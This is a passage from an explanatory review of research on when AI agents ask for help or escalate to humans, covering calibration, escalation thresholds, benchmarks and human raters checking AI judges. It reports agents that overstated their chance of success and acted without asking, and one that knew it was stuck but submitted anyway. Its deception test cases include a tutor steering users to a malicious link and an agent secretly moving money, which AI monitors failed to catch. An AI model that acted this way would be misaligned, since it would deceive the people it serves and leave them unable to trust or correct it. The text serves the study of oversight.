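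Probes use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, rather than its output. Researchers collect activations from many answers known to be right or wrong and train a small classifier to tell the two apart. Running the classifier takes almost no time, so an agent's software can do it at every step. But designers need labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and companies rarely give outsiders that access. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions also works on an agent's actions over a long task.

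*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an estimator that combines activations with statistics from the model's output. On two sets of questions, it separated right from wrong answers better than token entropy, semantic entropy and a probe that predicts semantic entropy. The comparison somewhat favours the new estimator because it learned from 512 questions of the same kind, labelled with whether the model had answered correctly, and none of the other methods learned from such labels.

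*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes methods that combine token probabilities with disagreement in meaning between sampled answers, which helps because each signal exposes some errors that the other misses. These methods still struggle to identify errors that the model repeats in every sample with high probability, because neither signal exposes them.

### Stated confidence compared with a step counter

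Uncertainty is harder to measure in an agent that searches, clicks and runs commands over many steps than in a model that answers a single question. Lin and colleagues had agents state, at every step, their confidence in the current action and the chance that the whole task would succeed. They then checked how well three signals separated successful runs from failed ones: the stated chance of success, the product of the action confidences so far, and the output of a simple model that used only the number of steps taken.

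The tasks were HotpotQA, where the agent has at most six steps to look up facts and answer a question, and ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores with a 50-step limit. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

| Agent and task | Stated chance of success | Product of action confidences | Step counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
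| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On the household chores, the number of steps taken predicted failure better than the agents' stated chance of success. Successful runs tend to finish early, while failing runs continue towards the limit, so a high step count is a warning. Llama's stated chance of success was usually higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Designers who want to use stated confidence as a trigger should first check that it predicts failure better than the step count does.

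The stated figures also became more overoptimistic as the runs went on. Over the first ten steps, Qwen's stated chance of success on the chores was 12 percentage points too low, and over the last ten it was 42 points too high. Llama's was 30 points too high early on and 83 points too high at the end. A rule that called a person when the stated chance fell below some level would not have called anyone in many of the runs where help was most needed.

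The agents' stated confidence in single actions gave little warning either. Qwen took its first wrong action about a third of the way through a run and Llama about a fifth, yet their average stated confidence at that step was 86% and 84%, respectively. The agents later undid the damage in about 60% of cases, but they had used so many steps that fewer than 11% of the runs with an error succeeded.

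Adjusting the forecasts to match past results fixes calibration but not discrimination. After adjustment, Llama's forecast at every step of every run was close to 11%, the average success rate across all steps. That made it almost perfectly calibrated but no more useful for deciding when to escalate than assistant A in the first section.

These models are small by current standards. Lin and colleagues also gave the HotpotQA questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model. It answered 72% correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen2.5-32B, but it was more overconfident, overstating its chance of success by about 25 points on the early steps. Its stated confidence ranked runs better than the step counter, whose AUROC was 0.495 because nearly all the runs were short. No strong model was run on the 50-step test, so the poor results on long tasks may not apply to the best current agents.

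### Uncertainty that builds up over many steps

The second signal multiplies the agent's confidence in each step, so small errors in those figures can compound into a large one. Suppose an agent is right on 95% of its steps and its errors are independent. It has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. If it reports 97% confidence at each step, the product is 54%, which overstates its chance of success by 18 percentage points.

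Clustered errors have the opposite effect, making the estimate too low. If one mistake tends to cause others, errors are concentrated in fewer runs, and more runs have none. In Qwen's ALFWorld runs, multiplying the true success rates of the first 20 steps gives 49%, but 62% of runs got that far without a wrong step. Designers can't assume that this effect cancels out overconfidence. In a companion test on chains of four questions, overconfidence added about 47 points to the estimated chance of success, while clustering changed it by only about five.

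Later steps can also treat an early guess as a fact. LProp, the system that Shi and colleagues built on their estimator, is designed to prevent this by passing on several weighted candidate answers, stored as activations rather than text. When new evidence arrives, it adjusts the weights and can change the answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, its AUROC was 0.80 with one model and 0.77 with another, compared with 0.42 to 0.70 for four earlier methods. The methods also gave different answers, so the errors to detect weren't the same for every method.

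In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small, cheap model reasons about the situation and proposes an action at each step. If the token probabilities of that action show too much uncertainty, a larger model reasons from scratch and chooses the action for that step instead. The small model then resumes with the next step.

The first experiment tested which part of the small model's output to measure for uncertainty. GPT-5.2 labelled 2,411 steps from 100 ALFWorld runs as right or wrong. Three token-based scores had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 when measured on the proposed action, but only 0.60 to 0.68 when measured on the reasoning before it. The signal may be weaker in the reasoning because a long passage involves many choices of wording that don't affect whether the step is right.

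In ReDAct, the designer decides how many calls to the large model an average run may use, and the software picks the threshold that would have produced that average in the 100 earlier runs. KnowNo instead fixes the success rate and lets the number of requests vary. ReDAct's method makes the number of calls easier to plan for, but it doesn't guarantee anything about errors. The number of calls is also only approximate, because the large model's actions lead to situations that didn't occur in the earlier runs.

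Over 400 ALFWorld tasks, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded on 68.3% by itself, and the large model GPT-5.2 succeeded on 78.3%. Together they reached 80.8% with the best of the three scores. Piatrashyn and colleagues conclude that handing about 15% of decisions to the large model can match its results at a fraction of the cost.

However, the uncertainty score accounts for only part of the improvement. When the software handed over steps at random, at about the same rate, the pair succeeded 77.0% of the time. Random handovers produced about 70% of the improvement, and the remaining 3.8 points could be due to chance. Random handovers may have helped because the small model often got stuck repeating itself, and another model can break the loop at almost any point.

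A person could not easily take the large model's place. The calibration runs averaged 24 steps, so handing over 15% of those steps would interrupt the person three or four times per household chore. Each time, the person would have to work out what the agent had done so far, make one decision and hand back control.

In Shaikh's system, a junior model writes an answer while the software estimates the chance that the answer will be right. If the estimate falls too low, a senior model takes over and does not hand back. The software starts from the junior model's usual success rate and adjusts the odds after each new token, according to how much more common that token's level of uncertainty was in past successes than in past failures.

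For example, a junior that is right 60% of the time starts with 3 to 2 odds of success. If the next signal is three times as common in failures as in successes, the odds fall to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance of success. A second such signal lowers the chance to 14%. This calculation treats the signals as independent, but neighbouring tokens usually resemble each other, so the estimate can move too fast.

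Most of the evidence comes from a simulation built to satisfy Shaikh's assumptions. The best policy reached 96.0% accuracy while handing over 40% of questions, compared with 90.1% for the senior model alone. Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from that lead, because the simulated senior is equally good at easy and hard questions. The simulation is more useful for showing how the method fails. When 30% of the junior's failures produced the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the handover rate fell from 47% to 37%. A supervisor watching only the number of requests would have thought things were improving.

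The one test with real models used 257 short programming tasks. The junior model solved 62.3% of them and the senior model 80.9%. The running estimate was barely better than chance at the start of an answer, with an AUROC of 0.51, and rose to 0.76 by the end. Even so, the policy solved 74.7% of tasks while handing over 37% of them to the senior, on average 29% of the way through the answer. It used about 30% less compute than a policy of similar accuracy that let the junior finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over.

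The senior also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior got wrong, so even perfect escalation could have fixed only 54 of them. The test used a single fixed threshold, and it is still unknown whether Shaikh's more complex rule for timing the handover would do better with real models.

### Asking a question or handing over the decision

A robot that asks "which bowl?" needs a fact that only its user can supply, and it continues the task once it has the answer, whereas an agent that passes a case to a supervisor gives up the decision. In the cost rule, a good question lowers *p*, the model's chance of error, while a handover replaces *p* with *h*, the reviewer's chance of error. A question is therefore useful even if the person answering could not do the task, since someone who has never written a program can still say what it is for.

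KnowNo uses the same trigger for clarification and for handing over control. A person who picks from the list is usually clarifying the instruction, and one who stops the robot because no option is right is taking over. The scores don't show which kind of help the robot needs. Suppose two bowls score 0.45 each. The user may not have said which one they want, or they may have asked for "the bowl that is safe to heat" and the model can't determine which that is. The user can quickly say which bowl they want, but may not know any better than the robot which one is safe to heat.

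Lin and colleagues describe research that distinguishes doubt about the instruction from doubt about facts, and has the agent question the user only about the instruction. The agent can't look up what the user wants, and asking users for facts they don't have tries their patience. In another study they describe, the agent estimates how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty about the user's aim, picks the best one, and asks it only if the gain is worth the interruption. For example, travel-booking software may be least sure whether the customer wants a window seat, but it should ask about the date first if a wrong date would ruin the trip.

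When a model is uncertain because it lacks skill rather than instructions, the case should go to someone better at the task, and the timing of the review matters more. An agent that might open the wrong file can close it again, so a check afterwards is enough, but one that might email the wrong person needs a reviewer before the message goes out. A threshold on uncertainty alone would treat the two the same if they were equally likely to fail.

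## Language models that decide for themselves when to hand over

Most of the robots and agents in the previous section asked for help when software detected a score crossing a threshold. Many agents have no such software. Instead, the developer tells the model that it may act or pass the case to a person, and the model chooses. This works like a self-assessment trigger, with the model in the trainee adviser's place. Nobody sets a threshold, but the model behaves as if it had one, and researchers can estimate it from the model's choices.

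### Measuring an implicit threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used records of four kinds of human decision to test eight language models. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. Each case came with a hint about how predictable it was, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

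Some hints were much stronger than others, so the researchers could plot how often each model escalated against how accurate its prediction was likely to be. They fitted a straight line and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. For example, if a model escalates 70% of cases at 60% accuracy and 30% at 90% accuracy, its implicit threshold is 75%.

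All eight models escalated less as accuracy rose, but their thresholds were far apart:

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could see escalations drop sharply without changing its instructions.

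The best threshold depends on the costs of errors and reviews. The experiment treats the human's recorded decision as the truth, so the reviewer is never wrong and Chow's rule applies. Under this rule, if an error costs four times as much as a review, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%.

The researchers then removed the hints, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy, which they inferred from the same line. If the model in the example escalates 30% of cases without hints, it is behaving as if it were 90% accurate. If its actual accuracy is 78%, it is overconfident by 12 points, and a threshold of 75% would in practice let it act at 63% accuracy.

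Models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons, each covering one model on one group of similar cases. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. These averages can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of Wikipedia comments.

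The researchers never asked the models how confident they were. Their method assumes that a model treats its own doubt the same way it treats a percentage in a hint, which may not be true. In an extra test on moral dilemmas, models escalated 68% to 100% of cases with or without hints, so the subject of a case can matter more than the model's likely accuracy.

### Changing the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to correct two of the models by telling them that an error was four times as bad as escalating, having them reason for longer, or doing both. The table shows how often each model made the better choice about whether to escalate, given that ratio.

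| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The fairest comparison is between the two rows in which the model was told the costs, because without them it couldn't work out which choice had the lower cost. With the costs stated, more reasoning improved Qwen by 15 points and GPT-5-mini by 11.

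Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the chance of error by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. Qwen then made the lower-cost choice almost every time, even on the film cases, which were not in its training data. But when the researchers removed the hints, its score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as a review. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. It had learned when to escalate given its chance of being right, but not how to estimate that chance. An organisation that already knows the accuracy for each kind of case could apply the same rule with a line of ordinary code.

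Other experiments gave mixed results on how well instructions alone can move a threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, tended to decline a question only if its confidence fell below 38.6%. When the researchers told it what threshold to use, it adjusted in the right direction but gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the proper weight. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) instead varied the penalty for wrong answers. Models still answered almost every question, even when the penalty was so high that they should have declined most of them. Models may be able to follow a given threshold but not work one out from the stakes, which would also explain why stating the stakes did so little for Qwen without extra reasoning.

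### Asking less when acting than when judging

Researchers usually test whether an agent will check with its user by showing the model a proposed action and asking whether it should go ahead. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether the answers predict what the model does when it carries out the task itself.

The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Most scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. In the first scenario, the agent proposes moving a picture to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. In the second, it proposes deleting the picture permanently.

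Pochampally then gave ten models 48 of the scenarios as tasks. The models no longer saw a proposed action and had to choose their own, using simulated tools. They could send the user a question instead of acting. All ten did so less often than they had chosen to ask for permission when judging the same scenarios. These six show the range:

| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
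| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

A company that wanted a cautious agent and looked only at the models' judgements would have picked Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but that model asked least often of the six when it acted.

The two tests differ in several ways, including the response format and whether the prompt mentions permission, so the experiment can't show what caused the drop. A switch to safer actions that needed no permission probably explains little of it, because two reviewers who checked a sample of calls to the proposed tool estimated that 94% to 96% carried out the action originally proposed. A similar gap appears without any tools. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often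 recognised an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered it directly when given only the question. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification.

A good score on judgement can also mislead because a system can get one without attending to what matters. To show this, Pochampally wrote a simple rule, after seeing the scenarios, that looks for risky words and for phrases that signal missing information. The rule matched the majority view of three human annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models' decisions changed as intended in 46% to 71% of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest agreement of any model, but raising the stakes never changed how often it chose to act.

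The annotators were computer science students who agreed unanimously on only 79 scenarios, so their labels are a rough guide to when an agent should ask. The drop between judging and acting and the effect of wording don't depend on those labels. Across five equivalent versions of the question, how often one model chose to act varied by 52.5 percentage points.

Models did much better with a written rule. Three models given explicit policies on when to ask applied them with 97% to 100% accuracy. A developer who can list the actions that always need permission, such as permanent deletion, can therefore leave less to the model's judgement.

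### Noticing that information is missing

An agent can ask for a missing fact only if it notices that the fact is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that an agent can't fill by searching or guessing. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". Many gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. The agent can send questions to a simulated human, who supplies the missing fact if the question is about one of the gaps.

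The models solved 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps in the database tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%. In 45% of the transcripts from one category of its failures, Claude recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. This is more like the ward staff who saw warning signs and didn't call than the picture labellers who couldn't tell which pictures were hard.

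Newer models do far better. In December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page showed Muse Wonder 1.0 solving 79.7% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 solving 77.3%, compared with 38.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.7% for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the paper, so the setup may have changed since then, but that can't explain such large differences within one leaderboard. These scores don't show how many needless questions each model asked.

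Models can be trained directly to ask better questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap and deducted 0.1 for each that didn't, with a further reward for the share of gaps it found. Under the question rewards alone, asking raises the expected reward when the chance of addressing a gap is above 25%, which in effect sets a threshold for asking. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

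Instructions can also have a large effect, but the effect varies by system. In *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), forcefully telling the agent that it must ask or fail raised the share of tasks solved by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 7% to 53%. The agent went from asking 0.5 questions per attempt to asking 4.7. The same approach raised the share solved by Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 to only 12%, and the best instructions the researchers found for it raised it to 15%.

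### Asking when help is sure to cost points

Models can also ask for help too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A right answer earned one point, whether it came from the model or from an expert it consulted, but consulting the expert incurred a waiting penalty. At the highest penalty, 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert could score at most −0.5, while a wrong answer of its own scored zero. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases.

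All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, as they should. But they took little account of how good or expensive the help was. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points under the cost rule from the first section. Instead, the changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. Adding a small charge for waiting increased requests by 12 to 14 points in four models. Telling the models that the expert would reply after 0 seconds also increased requests in five of them, so perhaps any mention of waiting draws attention to the expert.

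The models picked the larger of two numbers almost every time, but when they had to work out the better action from accuracies and costs, they were right on only 59% to 69% of trials. Giving them the expected score of each action largely fixed this. However, in a test of three of the models on science questions, a table of those scores made their own answers less accurate, by 6 to 36 points in the original setup.

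You et al. switched off the models' reasoning and read each decision from the first character of the response, which may have made the results worse. In a broader test of 46 models, 28 clearly asked more than 5% of the time when asking was sure to lose points, and 16 asked more than half the time.

Fine-tuning reduced the points that three of the models lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%, but it also made them less consistent between situations in which help was worth the same. In a separate test of eight models, You and colleagues left the answers as they were and used a rule outside the model to choose between its answer and the expert's. This gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. A version of the rule that used only each model's average accuracy did at least as well as one that used its confidence on each question, so the improvement came from comparing the two options properly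 rather than from the models' knowledge of their own errors.

To judge how well a model asks for help, we need to know when help would be useful as well as how often the model asks. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model and a person each controlled a figure in a maze, and either could reach the target for the team. Three capable models gave the person the first move in 77.5% to 82.5% of games when the person was closer to the target, and almost never otherwise. A weaker model, which finished only 22% of mazes alone, was not selective in this way. The models could see from the map who was closer, but an agent deciding whether to call a supervisor seldom has such direct evidence of which of them is likely to do better.

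### When the model's doubt doesn't match its errors

An agent that asks for help whenever it is uncertain will still miss errors if it is equally confident when it is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to find it among 24 similar ones. The researchers separately asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 how likely each piece was to be the right one, and measured how widely each model spread its probabilities.

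The models asked for clarification more often when they were less certain, but they asked on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns. Their uncertainty was also a poor guide to which placements were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.66, similar to that of people who used ChatGPT on the logic questions. If the models had signalled doubt whenever their uncertainty was above the median, they would have flagged 57% to 68% of their wrong placements and 41% to 48% of their right ones.

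Vague instructions raised both errors and uncertainty, so the signal worked to some extent there. Adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely affected uncertainty, because the model often put most of its probability on the wrong piece instead of dividing it between the look-alikes. The picture labellers were similarly overconfident on the harder pictures.

The researchers also tested whether expressions of doubt help a human partner. They had 210 people judge recorded moves, most of them without seeing the board.

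| Message from the AI | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and doubt added to about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and doubt added when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |

Precise descriptions helped people catch errors without any downside. Adding doubt based on the model's own uncertainty then stopped another 7 points of wrong moves, but it also lost 19 points of right ones. This was a harsh test because, on these moves, the model's uncertainty identified errors no better than chance. The result still shows that an agent that asks at the wrong moments can be worse than one that plainly describes what it has done.

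### How far the comparison with people holds

Language models can show both of the human faults described in earlier sections. When the model was wrong about the look-alike pieces, its confidence gave little sign of the error. In HiL-Bench, Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck but carried on anyway.

But a model's threshold is much easier to measure and change than a person's. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju needed only 250 test cases per condition, and it would be impractical to test a nurse that way before every shift. In the PRONTO trial, six months of work by trained facilitators did not significantly change how often hospital staff escalated. In contrast, one set of instructions made Codex ask about nine times as many questions. Every copy of a model also has the same faults, so a bad threshold affects every case at once, and a correction can too.

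A threshold for handing over that was measured with one prompt wording, or on judgements about proposed actions, may not apply once the agent is working with tools, so developers need to measure it in the setting where they will use the agent. Moving the threshold also doesn't make a model better at distinguishing the decisions it will get right from those it will get wrong.

Developers can also use the model's estimates without letting the model make the decision. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that weighs a question's expected benefit against the burden of asking it, similar to the travel-booking example in the previous section. The system satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about six points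 better than always asking. When users could correct a mistake afterwards, the calculation often favoured acting first.

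## Human raters called in where an AI judge is unsure

Developers also use language models as judges to check whether another model's answer is correct or an agent behaved honestly, because people can't read all of that output. To catch the judge's mistakes, some research teams ask people about the cases where its confidence is low and accept its verdict on the rest.

Most of these raters are members of the public who work online for an hourly rate, unlike the reviewers in a hospital or an advice office. On average, they are less accurate than the AI. Escalating to them helps only if they do better than the AI on the cases where it is unsure.

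### Checking facts in a chatbot's answers

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI judge was a version of Gemini that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations and reasons its way to a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the judge's confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

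The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually, and the majority vote of the five or six who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The routing rule kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the people's vote. That sent 280 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Combined accuracy rose to 89.3%.

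The 1.6-point gain is about 30 sentences. The AI had been right on about 169 of the 280 escalated sentences, so six in ten escalations were false. It made about 236 errors, roughly 125 of them on sentences above the threshold, which no rater would have seen. Jain and colleagues picked a threshold of 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

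### What to show the rater

An escalated sentence comes with everything the AI found out about it. The researchers gave nine groups of raters different parts of that material and compared them with a group that had no help. These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
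| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is inferred from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed it whether it was right or wrong, so they did little better than raters with no help. Quotations alone helped raters on sentences the AI judged correctly and did no harm on those it got wrong. Another group read two AI write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts and scored only 64.9%.

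When the researchers collected enough ratings with quotations to take majority votes, combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Part of that rise may come from practice, because earlier participants could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters' accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. These raters were less accurate when shown the AI's full write-up, with its verdict and confidence, than when given no help.

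Paying raters for accuracy didn't eliminate their over-reliance on the AI. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* also found that higher financial stakes did not significantly reduce the effect of the advice.

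A study of wildlife photographs also supports withholding the AI's verdict. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether each of 80 pictures that an AI had handed over contained an animal. For each picture, the screen showed the AI's prediction, a note that it had deferred, both or neither. People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. The researchers had chosen the pictures so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which made its predictions worthless as advice.

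Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants in their fact-checking experiment gave the AI's probability estimates too little weight rather than too much, mainly because they overrated their own knowledge. The best policy was still to accept the AI's confident verdicts and send the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's estimate on those uncertain cases added almost nothing, since an estimate near 50% contains little information.

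### A harder test on nine kinds of question

Rishub Jain, co-lead author on the fact-checking study, later directed a broader follow-up with a new team. It used 1,886 items from nine sources, and the team looked for tasks on which AI does much better than the public. Three of the sources tested whether a judge could spot deception. In one, an AI tutor secretly tried to make the user do something unsafe, such as click a suspicious link. In another, an assistant defended false answers, and in the third, an agent carried out sabotage alongside its assigned job. All three sources also included innocent examples.

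GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and its most common answer was treated as its final one. The researchers also asked it how confident it was. They used 40% of the data to adjust its stated confidence to match its actual accuracy and to fit the routing thresholds, then tested the result on the other 60%. They left out one set of simple factual questions because the AI got 98.3% of them right. More than 420 people took part, and about three of them answered each of the 952 test items unaided. The last column counts an item as right if either the people's majority vote or the AI was right, which gives the highest accuracy that perfect routing could achieve.

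| Task | Items | People | AI | With routing | Either right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up on the web | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Questions about long stories | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 89.4% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% | 78.4% |
| Very hard expert questions | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
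| Deception: tutor with a secret aim | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Deception: false answers | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Deception: sabotage | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |

Routing scored 0.4 points higher than the AI alone, a net gain of four items. Three were web look-ups, the task closest to the original fact-checking study, and one was a science question.

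People were right where the AI was wrong on only 85 items, or 8.9%, so no routing rule could have gained more than 8.9 points. The rule sent just nine of those 85 to people. Depending on the rule, between 93% and 99% of all items stayed with the AI, and its average confidence explains why a higher threshold would not have helped much:

| Who was right | Items | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
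| Both | 390 | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 266 | 0.77 |
| Only the people | 85 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.52 |

The AI was least confident on the items that nobody got right, so asking people about those would waste their time. The 85 items that people could have corrected were in the middle of its confidence range, mixed with many that only the AI got right. Even a threshold chosen in hindsight, using the test items, reached only 69.5%.

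The researchers partly blame the confidence scores, which they describe as similarly distributed over right and wrong answers. That description fits some tasks better than others. On a sample of 191 items from eight sources, the best measure they tried had an AUROC of 0.81, which is typical of language models on factual questions. On the 306 deception transcripts, all 39 measures were close to 0.50, or chance, mainly because the AI was wrong on about 40% of the sabotage transcripts while its confidence stayed high. People also could have helped most on the sabotage transcripts, where perfect routing would have added 21.9 points but the actual rules added none.

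### What happened to the items that reached a rater

The follow-up examined 122 test items on which the AI had low confidence. The AI was right on 37.7% of them, individual people on 28.4%, and a majority vote of those people on 35.2%. Handing all the low-confidence items to people would therefore have lowered accuracy. In the earlier study, people had beaten the AI by 11 points on low-confidence sentences.

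A new group of 46 raters saw the AI's two most likely answers to each item, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy was 38.3%, ten points higher than without help and about the same as the AI's own. On the 46 items the AI got right, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the extra correct answers were therefore on items where the AI's answer could have been used without a human. When the AI was wrong, raters adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

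The suggestions worked best when they made checking easier for raters, for example by pointing to one passage in a long story. On tedious puzzles, some raters seem to have accepted a wrong suggestion instead of working out the answer. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion when the second was correct.

Another 59 raters answered parts of questions, without seeing a proposed answer to the whole question. GPT-5-mini split each item into about nine subtasks, answered those on which its confidence was at least 0.8, left the rest (about a fifth) to a person, and combined the results into a final answer. This raised accuracy from 45% to 55% on the web look-ups, which often involve several separate facts, but accuracy fell from 50% to 8% on graduate-level science. Both samples were small, with 20 web look-ups and 12 science questions.

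On deception, the method got all 17 items wrong. In one conversation, a tutor who was supposedly helping with gardening tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI split the case into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In a sabotage case, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account. The AI produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheets and payments, answered all of them with high confidence and sent none to a person. Human help on uncertain subtasks can't correct a list that leaves out the relevant question.

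The researchers caution that all their raters were laypeople and that experts might do much better, especially on the science questions. They tested a single model, which may have seen some of the public questions in training. The study was far too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points. If the true gain were that size, a study like this would have a 5.4% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, hardly more than the 5% chance if there were no gain.

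### Why well-matched partners do better

Handing pictures to people raised accuracy from 77% to 87% in the image-labelling experiment, where people and the AI were close in skill and people could correct a little over half of the AI's errors. In the follow-up, the AI was 19 points more accurate than people, who could correct 85 of its 296 errors (29%). In the cost rule's terms, *h* was above *p* on many items where *p* was high, so the AI's doubt was a poor guide to whether a person would do better.

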